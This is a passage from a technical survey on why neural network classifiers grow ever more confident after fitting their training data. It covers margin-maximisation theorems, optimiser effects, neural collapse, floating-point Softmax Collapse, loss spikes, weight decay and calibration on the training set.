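After a while $e^m$ is much larger than $m$, so $e^m \approx ct$ and $m \approx \ln(ct)$. The probability of the wrong class, $1/(1 + e^m)$, is then about $1/(ct)$, and so is the loss. With $c = 1$:

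| Confidence | Margin | Loss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.105 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01005 | 103 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.00100 | 1,005 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.00010 | 10,007 |

Each additional nine in the model's confidence, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as long as the one before, because an example's gradient is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong classes. A learning rate ten times as high would raise the margin at any late time by only ln 10, or about 2.3.

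### Scale and direction

In a linear model, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The vector's length multiplies every logit, so for a given direction it determines how confident the predictions are. After interpolation the length keeps growing, but the direction can also keep changing, so the model's predictions can still change.

Both changes are visible with a single training example $x$. Suppose $x$ has length 1 and the weights start with length 1 at a right angle to it. Every gradient step points along $x$, so the part of the weights at a right angle to $x$ never changes. The part along $x$ grows like $\ln t$, so the weights slowly turn towards $x$. They are still 8.2 degrees away at $t = 1{,}000$, 4.1 degrees at one million and 2.1 degrees at a trillion.

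With many examples, each one pulls the weights towards its own input, and the examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate. If two examples have margins of 3 and 6, the first pulls about 19 times as hard as the second. If the weights double in length, the margins become 6 and 12 and the ratio rises to about 400. At three times the length, it is about 8,100. In the long run, only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, known as support vectors, still affect the direction of the weights.

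### The theorem for linear classifiers

Soudry and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem. It covers a two-class linear classifier without a constant term, on training data that some weight vector separates perfectly. The loss must be smooth and decrease towards zero, and its slope must shrink like $e^{-m}$ for large margins, as the slope of the logistic loss does. Gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, with a fixed step size below a limit that depends on the data and the loss. The starting weights can be anything. After $t$ steps the weights are

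$$w(t) = \hat{w} \ln t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\, w \cdot x_n \geq 1 \ \text{ for all } n$$

For almost every dataset, the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded, and in the degenerate cases it grows no faster than $\ln \ln t$. The weights therefore grow like $\ln t$, and their direction converges to that of $\hat{w}$, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

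An example's distance from the separating plane is its margin divided by the length of the weight vector. The shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 therefore also leaves the widest gap between the plane and the nearest examples, so its direction is the maximum-margin direction. The hard-margin support vector machine, an older method, looks for this plane explicitly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the same direction, even though the loss has no explicit term for maximising the margin.

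In a test dataset that Soudry and colleagues built, the support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one class and their negatives in the other. The max-margin solution is $\hat{w} = (0.5, 0.5)$, which gives all four points a margin of 1. The growing part of the weights, $\hat{w} \log t$, is (3.45, 3.45) after 1,000 steps and (6.91, 6.91) after a million.

The proof first shows that the weights grow without limit. Some vector $w_*$ separates the data, and every example's contribution to the gradient descent update has a positive component along $w_*$. The contributions therefore can't cancel, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient towards zero, which requires every margin, and therefore the weights, to go to infinity.

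If the weights settle into some direction, the support vectors dominate the gradient, so in the limit the weights are a sum of support vectors with positive coefficients. The support vectors also have margins of exactly 1, and all other examples have larger margins. Together, these properties are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the minimisation problem above, which any solution must satisfy. For a linear classifier, only the true solution satisfies them.

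The growth is logarithmic because two rates match. If the margin of a support vector is about $\ln t$, its contribution to the gradient is about $e^{-\ln t} = 1/t$ in size, and $\ln t$ also increases by about $1/t$ per step. Soudry and colleagues then prove the harder part, which is that the weights converge in direction and that the other examples and the remainder don't upset this match.

A model can include a constant term by treating it as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, and the theorem still holds. But the solution then keeps the constant small along with the other weights, so it generally differs from the plane that a standard support vector machine finds.

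With more than two classes, training with cross-entropy on almost every separable dataset also makes the weights of each class grow like $\ln t$. They grow in the direction of the solution to a multiclass problem that requires the correct logit to exceed every other by at least 1. Soudry and colleagues saw roughly the same logarithmic growth in the last layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

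The formula also applies to new inputs. The logit of an input $x$ is $\hat{w} \cdot x$ times $\ln t$, plus a bounded remainder, so the odds that the model gives its preferred class grow like $t$ raised to the power $|\hat{w} \cdot x|$. For an input as far from the plane as the support vectors, the odds grow like $t$. At half that distance they grow like $\sqrt{t}$, so a thousandfold increase in the odds takes a million times as many steps. The odds grow just as fast when the prediction is wrong, which is why the loss on held-out data eventually rises.

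### How slowly the direction settles

In the same theorem, the loss falls like $1/t$, while the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\ln t$. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it while the loss falls a thousandfold. A model's predictions can therefore still be changing when its training loss looks negligible.

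The direction of the weights may still be far from its limit when a realistic training run ends. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on standard image and text benchmarks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They froze all but the last layer of a trained network and trained a new last layer from scratch, using held-out data and the logistic loss with no regularisation. After ten times the usual number of steps, the layer had still not reached the maximum-margin solution. The smallest margin in a group of examples was also a poor guide to test accuracy on that group, with correlations ranging from −0.14 to 0.53.

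The result depends on how quickly the tail of the loss shrinks. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) show that the weights still converge to the maximum-margin direction for a wide family of losses whose tails shrink faster than any power of the margin, but not for losses with polynomial tails. If the loss behaves like $1/m$ at margin $m$, its slope is $1/m^2$, so an example at margin 3 contributes four times as much to the gradient as one at margin 6. Doubling the weights leaves this ratio at four, so examples far from the boundary never stop influencing the direction. Nacson and colleagues also prove that, among losses that reach the maximum margin with a fixed step size, the exponential tail gives the fastest convergence, though only at a rate of $1/\ln t$.

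Larger steps speed up convergence to the maximum margin much more than a different loss does. If the step size grows in inverse proportion to the gradient, the gap to the maximum margin shrinks like $\ln t/\sqrt{t}$. Confidence also rises faster. In the one-example model, the margin then increases at a constant rate, so each additional nine of confidence (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about as long as the previous one instead of ten times as long.

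### Deep networks

A deep network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $s$ multiplies its outputs by $s^L$. This is true of a network with $L$ layers, ReLU activations and no bias terms (constants added to each layer's sums). Doubling all the weights of such a network with three layers multiplies its logits by eight without changing any predicted class, so the scale of the weights can be separated from their direction, as in a linear model.

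Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analyse how homogeneous networks train on cross-entropy. They assume that the total training loss drops below ln 2 at some point, which guarantees zero training error, but they don't show that training gets this far. They divide the smallest training margin by $\|\theta\|^L$, where $\theta$ is the vector of all the weights and $L$ is the network's order of homogeneity. This normalised margin depends only on the direction of $\theta$, so scaling up the weights doesn't change it.

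Under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases from then on, and it strictly increases whenever the direction of the weights is still changing. The length of the weights and the loss follow

$$\|\theta\| \sim (\ln t)^{1/L}, \qquad \mathcal{L} \sim \frac{1}{t\,(\ln t)^{2 - 2/L}}$$

where $\sim$ leaves out constant factors. Since the logits scale with $\|\theta\|^L$, the margins still grow roughly like $\ln t$. With $L = 1$ the formulas give the linear rates. With more layers the loss falls slightly faster, because the outputs of a network with larger weights respond more strongly to each change in them. Going from a thousand to a million units of time, the loss of a three-layer network falls by a factor of about 2,500 instead of 1,000.

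Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin kept rising, but only to about 0.00018. With a learning rate that increased as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below $10^{-800}$.

The direction of the weights is less clear than in the linear case. Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights keep returning to satisfies the KKT conditions of the corresponding margin problem. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) closed one gap in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* by proving that the weights settle into a single direction. Their theorem needs a technical condition, which common network layers meet, to exclude functions with endless small oscillations, because the weights would circle forever on some of them. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the normalised margins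 of individual images also levelled off in a DenseNet, an architecture the theorem does not cover.

In a deep network, however, satisfying the KKT conditions does not guarantee a maximum margin. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that even for two-layer ReLU networks, the point that training reaches may not be a local optimum of the margin problem, so nearby weights could give a larger normalised margin. The theorems therefore do not support the claim that deep networks "maximise the margin". Growing confidence requires only that the normalised margin stays positive while the weights grow.

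Lyu and Li's results for gradient descent with discrete steps also require smooth activations, which excludes ReLUs, and none of their theorems covers bias terms. Few practical networks are exactly homogeneous. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, breaks homogeneity. For example, a residual network might compute $(1 + w_1)\,w_2\,x$, which equals $w_1 w_2 x + w_2 x$. Doubling both weights quadruples the first term but only doubles the second.

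Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theory to networks like this one. With both weights at 100, the second term is 1% of the first, and its share keeps shrinking as the weights grow. Cai and colleagues call a network near-homogeneous if, roughly, everything except its leading term grows more slowly than that term. This definition allows bias terms, residual connections and smooth activations such as GELU, which many language models use.

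The starting condition is stricter, because the loss must at some point become so small, relative to the size of the lower-order terms, that these terms can no longer undo the fit. From then on the loss and the weights follow the same formulas as in the homogeneous case, and the direction of the weights converges. If the network's output is also continuously differentiable in its weights, which again excludes ReLUs, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for the leading term alone. The theorems cover two classes and the exponential loss $e^{-m}$.

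Cai and colleagues show that any near-homogeneous network can meet the starting condition if its leading term can separate the data. Their proof that training reaches this condition covers only a small two-layer network on symmetric, linearly separable data. The theory excludes normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, and the softmax attention used in most language models. It therefore covers a ResNet without batch normalisation, but not the usual version with it. The last layer of a normalised network can still raise confidence as its weights grow. Soudry and colleagues note that their linear theorem applies directly to that layer if its inputs stop changing and are linearly separable.

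### Adam and Muon

Much modern training uses optimisers other than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's recent gradients have been, so every weight moves by a similar amount. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it is equally strong in all of the matrix's directions. On a small dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent moved towards the usual maximum-margin direction, but Adam had not converged to it after two million epochs.

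A single example with features (3, 1) and label +1 shows how gradient descent and Adam can differ. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights along the example, so they stay proportional to (3, 1). An idealised Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient moves both weights by the same amount, so they stay proportional to (1, 1). Both models fit the example and grow more confident about it. For a new input (−1, 2), the first model's score is proportional to −3 + 2 = −1 and the second's to −1 + 2 = +1, so they predict opposite classes with growing confidence.

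Gradient descent and sign steps maximise different margins because gradient descent measures the size of the weights by their ordinary length and sign steps by the largest single weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves a version of this for deep networks. For Adam, the limiting direction of the weights satisfies the KKT conditions of the margin problem in which size is the largest single weight. The same holds for Muon when size is the largest factor by which any of the weight matrices can stretch a vector.

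The theorems assume two classes, a homogeneous network that is smooth in its weights, infinitely small steps and a learning rate that shrinks over time. They also assume that the weights converge in direction to a solution with a positive margin. Ji and Telgarsky proved this convergence for gradient flow, but nobody has proved it for Adam or Muon. For both optimisers, the question remains open for plain ReLU networks and non-homogeneous networks.

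Gronich and Vardi tested the prediction by training two-layer networks to sort 2,048 MNIST digits into even and odd, until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Normalised gradient descent had the largest margin by ordinary length, Muon by its own measure, and Adam and Signum, an optimiser that uses only the signs of averaged gradients, by the largest-weight measure. ReLU networks showed the same pattern, although the theorems don't cover them. The direction assumption also looked reasonable, since the cosine similarity between the current and final weights stayed above 0.99 from halfway through training.

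Adam also makes confidence grow faster, because its steps barely shrink as the gradients get smaller. With sign steps of a fixed size, the margin of a single example rises at a constant rate. Going from 99% to 99.99% confidence then takes only as long as reaching 99%, whereas with gradient descent it takes nearly a hundred times as long.

Practical versions of Adam, however, add a tiny constant to the number they divide by. If the gradients become much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent, and in an earlier analysis that kept the constant, it converged to the ordinary maximum margin. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because it is usually negligible throughout real training.

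### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers known as its features, and the final linear layer computes the logits from them. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported that these features often become strikingly regular when training continues past zero error, an effect they called neural collapse. It has four parts:

- The features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
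- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With three classes the angles between them are 120 degrees, and with ten classes about 96 degrees.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

Under complete neural collapse, all training examples of a class would have the same logits, and by symmetry every class would have the same margin, so the network would be equally confident about every training example. Calibration on the training set would then depend only on this shared confidence, which would rise as the weights grew further.

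Early theory mostly ignored the optimiser, which suggested that neural collapse would appear with any optimiser. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) with about 3,900 training runs, mostly of two small convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They found that strong collapse within ordinary training times required weight decay and also depended on how the optimiser applied it.

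Adam adds the weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it, which Zhao and colleagues call coupled weight decay. The popular variant AdamW shrinks the weights directly, in a separate step. These are typical results for one of the networks on FashionMNIST, where lower numbers mean stronger collapse:

| Optimiser | Spread within classes | Mismatch between final weights and class means | Size of the summed final weights |
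|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.78 | 5.33 |

The last column is a new test of whether collapse is complete. If it is, the final layer's weight vectors for all classes sum to zero. Under gradient descent, each example raises the weights of its own class in proportion to $1 - p$ and lowers those of the other classes by the same total amount, so the loss never changes the sum, while weight decay shrinks it from its initial value.

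Sign steps upset this balance. With ten classes, they can raise one class's weights by one unit and lower the other nine classes' weights by one unit each, so the sum across classes drifts by eight units per step. Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum settles above zero with separate weight decay, as in AdamW, but can return to zero with coupled weight decay and a suitably shrinking learning rate. Their proofs use sign steps in a simplified model with fixed, already collapsed features, so they only partly explain the experiments.

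AdamW evidently doesn't prevent every part of neural collapse. The features can collapse without the final layer's weights lining up with the class means. In the AdamW run with the best alignment, the spread within classes was only 0.01, lower than in the best Adam run, and the class means were spread very evenly, but the final weights still didn't line up with them. When Zhao and colleagues moved gradually from AdamW to Adam while keeping the total weight decay fixed, collapse became stronger but validation accuracy barely changed.

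Hill and colleagues looked for collapse in ordinary fine-tuning, where a network trained on one large dataset is trained further on a smaller one. They used a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and the language model BERT on two text datasets. The spread within classes fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the standard number of steps. The final spread was within a factor of ten of the spread on held-out data.

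Their measurement may have been stricter than necessary. It used 100,352 numbers per image, which matches a ResNet-50's 2,048 feature maps at all 49 image positions, but the final layer normally receives only the average of each map. Features can differ from position to position and still have nearly identical averages, so the final layer's inputs may have collapsed more than the measured features did.

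## What limits the growth of confidence

The theorems on growing margins assume exact arithmetic and a loss that does not penalise large weights. In practice, computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round a probability close enough to one to exactly one. Most training also uses weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

### Rounding in the softmax sum

A computer stores a number as a fixed count of significant binary digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. The format bf16 has 8 significant bits, fp32 has 24 and fp64 has 53. Because the count is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers get smaller as the numbers approach zero. In fp32 the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012, but the format can hold values as small as $10^{-38}$.

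Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, use the logits 9, −9 and −9 as an example, with the first class correct. In fp32, standard software goes through these steps:

1. It subtracts the largest logit from all three, which guards against overflow. The logits become 0, −18 and −18.
2. It exponentiates them, giving 1, 0.0000000152 and 0.0000000152.
3. It adds them up. The exact total is 1.0000000305, which is closer to 1 than to the next fp32 number, so the computed total is exactly 1.
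4. It divides by the total. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, and the loss is −ln 1 = 0.
5. It computes the gradients. For the correct logit the gradient is the probability minus 1, which is now 0. For each wrong logit it is the probability itself, 0.0000000152, which fp32 stores without trouble because it is near zero.

In exact arithmetic the loss is 0.0000000305, the correct logit's gradient is −0.0000000305, and the three gradients add up to zero. After rounding, the correct logit's gradient becomes zero while the wrong logits' gradients remain nonzero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this failure Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

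Let $S$ be the sum of the exponentials for the wrong classes after the shift, so that the correct class has the probability $1/(1+S)$. In a format with $b$ significant bits, the gap above 1 is $2^{1-b}$, and adding less than half of it to 1 changes nothing. Collapse therefore sets in when $S < 2^{-b}$, or

$$-\ln S > b \ln 2$$

as Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives. The quantity $-\ln S$ is the log-odds of the correct class. With two classes it equals the margin, and with ten it is at most 2.2 lower. In the example it is 18 − ln 2 = 17.3.

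| Format | Significant bits | Log-odds at which collapse begins | Probability left for the wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| fp32 | 24 | 16.6 | 0.000006% |
| fp64 | 53 | 36.7 | 0.00000000000001% |

Prieto and colleagues put the fp32 threshold at about 16 because they compare $S$ with the whole gap between 1 and the next fp32 number, instead of half of it. The experiments of Barron and colleagues match the higher threshold that comes from using half the gap.

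Under gradient descent, the margin of a single example grows only logarithmically, so numerical precision strongly affects when collapse happens. In the one-example model with $c = 1$, the margin reaches the bf16 threshold after about 260 units of time, the fp32 threshold after 17 million and the fp64 threshold after $9 \times 10^{15}$. Adam's steps barely shrink, so it takes only about three times as long to reach the fp32 threshold as the bf16 threshold.

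Plain gradient descent can also stall before the softmax rounds the confidence to 1, because a small enough update is lost to rounding and leaves the weight unchanged. Suppose a model with one weight is trained on one example with input 1, at a learning rate of 0.1. Neighbouring fp32 numbers around 12 are about 0.00000095 apart. Once the margin reaches about 12.2, each update is less than half that gap, and the weight stops moving at a confidence of 99.9995%. Prieto and colleagues saw more and more updates disappear this way when they trained a perceptron with gradient descent on modular addition. Adam largely avoids the problem because it enlarges small gradients.

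### Logit scaling and stalled learning

Prieto and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts held-out data well only much later. Their main task was arithmetic modulo 113, in which the network receives two whole numbers below 113 and must output, for example, the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They usually trained on 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They also used sparse parity, where the label indicates whether a few chosen bits of a long string contain an odd number of ones, and a set of only 200 MNIST digits. The networks were a perceptron with two hidden layers and a transformer with one layer.

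After training accuracy reached 100%, the weight updates increasingly pointed in the direction that only scales up the logits. Their cosine similarity with that direction rose to 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 is a perfect match. The networks therefore grew more confident but not more accurate, and then underwent Softmax Collapse. On modular addition without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, and it reached a higher level with fp64 than with fp32. With a small enough training set, collapse began before test accuracy improved at all.

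To test whether the missing gradient was responsible, Prieto and colleagues removed the correct-class gradients from epoch 6,000 onwards in a network that was learning to generalise, and its progress stopped.

One of two tested remedies, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, $x + 1$ for positive logits and $1/(1-x)$ for negative ones. The logits 9, −9 and −9 then become 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the confidence is 10/10.2, or 98%. With StableMax, perceptrons generalised without weight decay on tasks where they had stayed at chance accuracy with the ordinary softmax.

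The other remedy, ⊥Grad, leaves the softmax alone and removes the part of the gradient $g$ that points along the current weights $\theta$:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta \cdot g}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

With very small steps, the length of the weight vector then stays constant, so a homogeneous network cannot gain confidence just by scaling up its weights. Networks trained this way skipped the long phase of overfitting. One transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 training steps.

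### The corrected formula

Barron and colleagues repaired the softmax itself. Writing $m$ for the log-odds, so that $S = e^{-m}$, the gradient on the correct logit has two algebraically equal forms:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1 \;=\; -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Standard software uses the left-hand form, which loses $e^{-m}$ as soon as the denominator rounds to 1. The right-hand form keeps it because $e^{-m}$ is also in the numerator. The corrected code leaves the largest logit out of the sum and computes the loss, $\ln(1 + S)$, with the standard function log1p, which takes $S$ as its input and never computes $1 + S$. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, this gives the right loss and gradients that sum to zero, even in fp32. The formula stays accurate up to log-odds of about 88, where $e^{-m}$ becomes too small for fp32 to represent accurately.

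The first published code also had a bug, which Maaz found by running the code on randomly generated inputs. The gradients became undefined when every logit but one was effectively minus infinity, which happens routinely inside the attention layers of language models. Barron and colleagues have since corrected the code and report that the version that produced their results did not have the bug.

### Sudden loss spikes

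When a network is trained with Adam far past zero error, the loss sometimes stays near zero for a long time, jumps abruptly, and falls again. Vimal Thilak and colleagues described this pattern in 2022 as the slingshot mechanism. Barron and colleagues trace it to rounding. When every example in a batch is above the collapse threshold, almost no gradient is left, and Adam's running estimate of gradient size decays towards zero. Weight decay, or the remaining push on the wrong classes, eventually moves a few examples back below the threshold, and their correct-class gradients return. Adam divides these gradients by its tiny estimate and takes a huge step, which ruins the fit.

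*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for training without weight decay. In this account, the unbalanced gradients push the average of the final layer's weights away from the average feature vector, and each makes the other grow exponentially. Most of this growth adds the same amount to every logit, which does not change the probabilities, but it also shrinks the margins of the examples closest to the boundary until their gradients return. At a spike, typical changes to the final layer's weights rose from about 0.00001 to 0.0004. Computing only the loss in fp64 removed the spikes, which is strong evidence that rounding causes them.

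Spikes can cause lasting drops in test accuracy. Barron and colleagues trained a perceptron to compute $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard loss, test accuracy was 61% when the margins reached the fp32 threshold, and a single spike then cut it to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising, to 85%.

### Why weight decay gives the loss a minimum

Weight decay limits confidence by design, unlike rounding, which is a side effect of the hardware. It adds the penalty $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. Once the cross-entropy is near zero, doubling the weights reduces it only slightly but quadruples the penalty. The penalised loss therefore has its minimum at finite weights, where confidence is below one.

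In the model with one weight and one example with input 1, the margin $m$ equals the weight. The penalised loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m}) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}m^2$, and its slope is zero when

$$\frac{1}{1+e^m} = \alpha m$$

The left side is the probability of the wrong class, so the equation gives the confidence directly:

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Margin at the minimum | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 96.6% |
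| 0.0001 | 7.23 | 99.93% |
| 0.000001 | 11.38 | 99.999% |

Making the penalty a hundred times weaker adds only about 4 to the margin. Confidence also depends on the size of the input. If the input were 10 instead of 1, the same margin would need a weight a tenth as large, and the penalty on it would be a hundred times smaller, so $\alpha = 0.01$ would give the 99.93% in the second row. Real networks can likewise reach high confidence under weight decay if their features are large. Early stopping also keeps the weights small, and label smoothing changes the labels so that the best logits are finite.

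Prieto and colleagues explain the long delay in grokking with the same trade-off. At first, scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty, so the network overfits with growing confidence. Once the two effects balance, the loss can fall further only through changes that do more than scale the logits.

### Adam's epsilon

With AdamW, the balance lies at a much higher confidence. Write ε for the tiny constant that Adam adds to the number it divides by, usually $10^{-8}$, and $\lambda$ for the strength of AdamW's separate weight decay. Training stands still when the gradient step and the decay cancel for every weight $\theta$:

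$$\frac{g}{|g| + \varepsilon} = -\lambda\theta$$

While the gradient $g$ is much larger than ε, the left side has a size of about 1 however small $g$ becomes, so the margin keeps growing at nearly full speed. Only when $g$ drops below ε does the push weaken and let weight decay catch up. Since $g$ shrinks like $e^{-m}$, Barron and colleagues conclude that the log-odds settle at roughly

$$m^\star \approx \ln(1/\varepsilon)$$

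For the default ε this is 18.4. The wrong classes then share a probability of about ε, so the confidence is about 99.999999%.

The prediction closely matched the measurements in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 31. For ε of $10^{-8}$, $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-16}$, the formula predicts log-odds of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, and the measured values with the corrected loss were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. Without weight decay, the log-odds exceeded $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and kept rising.

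In the one-weight model, weight decay does little to restrain AdamW. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and the default ε, the margin settles at 19.8, and the model gives the wrong class a probability of about 2.5 in a billion. Gradient descent with an equally strong penalty stops at 96.6% confidence in the correct class. Much stronger decay can stop AdamW sooner, because it keeps each weight below roughly $1/\lambda$.

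Even without weight decay, weight growth can slow once the weights reach a size of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) prove that, for linear classifiers trained with shrinking step sizes, Adam starts to behave like gradient descent at this size, and the weights then grow only logarithmically in the sum of the step sizes.

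At the default ε, the equilibrium of 18.4 lies just above the fp32 threshold of 16.6, so a network trained with the standard loss meets the rounding problem before weight decay can stop it. Raising ε to $10^{-7}$ lowers the equilibrium to 16.1, and the problem goes away. These are the results for addition modulo 31 with the default ε and $\lambda = 1$:

| Loss computed in | Test accuracy, standard loss | Test accuracy, corrected loss | Final log-odds, standard loss | Final log-odds, corrected loss |
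|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 93.3% | 100.0% | 5.1 | 17.9 |
| fp32 | 94.3% | 100.0% | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| fp64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 17.9 | 17.9 |

Accuracy with the standard loss varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points in bf16 and fp32, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the change in margin. The fix also makes the networks more confident. In bf16, final log-odds of 5.1 correspond to a confidence of 99.4%, so rounding had been acting as a crude cap on confidence. Rounding is a poor substitute for regularisation because it also stops the network from learning.

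### Larger networks

Barron and colleagues tested their formula only on small arithmetic tasks that a network can fit perfectly, and say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because weight decay usually keeps margins below the fp32 threshold, and because training on small random batches makes it unlikely that all examples collapse together.

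Individual examples do collapse in larger networks, however. Liu and colleagues trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for a million steps without weight decay. About half of the images ended with a loss of exactly zero, although no spikes appeared. They also trained a GPT-style language model with 110 million parameters without weight decay. In each step, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) had exactly zero loss. These tokens, such as "org" after "example.", were highly predictable. Most text is far less predictable, so a language model is less able to become extremely confident everywhere.

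For the same reason, remedies that greatly improve results on the arithmetic tasks do little for ordinary ones. Prieto and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on image datasets for 100 epochs with mild weight decay, using ordinary softmax, ⊥Grad or StableMax. All three reached about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ordinary softmax reached 69.3%, ⊥Grad 69.0% and StableMax 65.9%. ⊥Grad did help on CIFAR-100, raising accuracy from 60.0% to 62.7%. In a small GPT-2 language model, StableMax lowered top-five accuracy from 60.5% to 51.9%.

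Another rounding error affects language models, and the corrected softmax does not remove it. Adam tends to shift all the logits by the same amount, which would not change the probabilities in exact arithmetic. But between 128 and 256, bf16 can represent only whole numbers. Logits of 183.4 and 182.6 therefore both become 183, and two tokens get equal probabilities when one should be 2.2 times as likely as the other.

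Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained models with 28 million parameters on about 28 times the usual amount of text, without weight decay and at a deliberately high learning rate. Models that computed the final layer in bf16 eventually diverged, while those that computed it in fp32 stayed stable. Barron and colleagues' correction delayed the divergence in bf16 but did not prevent it, and the logits kept growing. Weight decay also delays such failures. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over fully to larger models trained at normal learning rates.

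## Calibration measured on the training data

An interpolating network becomes better calibrated on its training set as it grows more confident. Its accuracy on that set is 100%, and further training raises its confidence towards that value.

### After interpolation

If every training margin is positive, accuracy is 1 in every bin that holds any predictions, however one draws the bins. Confidence is at most 1, so the gap in bin $B_m$ is $1 - \text{conf}(B_m)$. The weighted sum of the gaps is

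$$\text{ECE}_{\text{train}} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(1 - \text{conf}(B_m)\big) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the label of example $i$. Training ECE is therefore one minus the mean confidence. The bins have dropped out of the formula, so their number and width no longer matter.

The mean training loss is an upper bound on the training ECE. Each example contributes $-\ln p$ to the loss and $1 - p$ to the ECE, and $-\ln p$ is greater than $1 - p$ except at $p = 1$, where they are equal. For the three images with confidences of 0.6, 0.99 and 0.99999, the training ECE is 0.137 and the loss is 0.174. Multiplying all logits by ten reduces both to about 0.0057.

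The factors that control how confidence grows therefore also control training ECE. In the one-example model, gradient descent lowers training ECE in proportion to $1/t$. In the one-weight model, a weight decay penalty of 0.01 stops ECE from falling below 3.4%, whereas AdamW with a decay of the same strength lets it fall to a few parts in a billion.

Interpolation alone does not bring training ECE to zero. Morosini and colleagues also trained networks with the squared loss, which pushes the correct logit to 1 and the others to 0. With ten classes, a network that fits these targets perfectly has a softmax confidence of $e/(e+9)$, or 0.23, and a training ECE of 0.77. This happens because the loss treats the logits as the final outputs, but the softmax then changes their values. Morosini and colleagues instead attribute it to the squared loss not being proper, but the squared error of probabilities,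 the Brier score, is strictly proper. Cross-entropy has no finite target for the logits, so the margins keep growing and the ECE keeps falling.

Morosini and colleagues express the same link in terms of margins. With $K$ classes, let $S$ be the sum of $e^{z_j - z_y}$ over the wrong classes, so that $1 - p = S/(1+S)$. The largest term in $S$ is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, and there are $K-1$ terms. Hence $1-p$ is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$ and, for positive margins, at least $e^{-m}/K$. Averaging over the training set gives

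$$\frac{1}{K}\,Q \;\leq\; \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} \;\leq\; (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-m_i}$$

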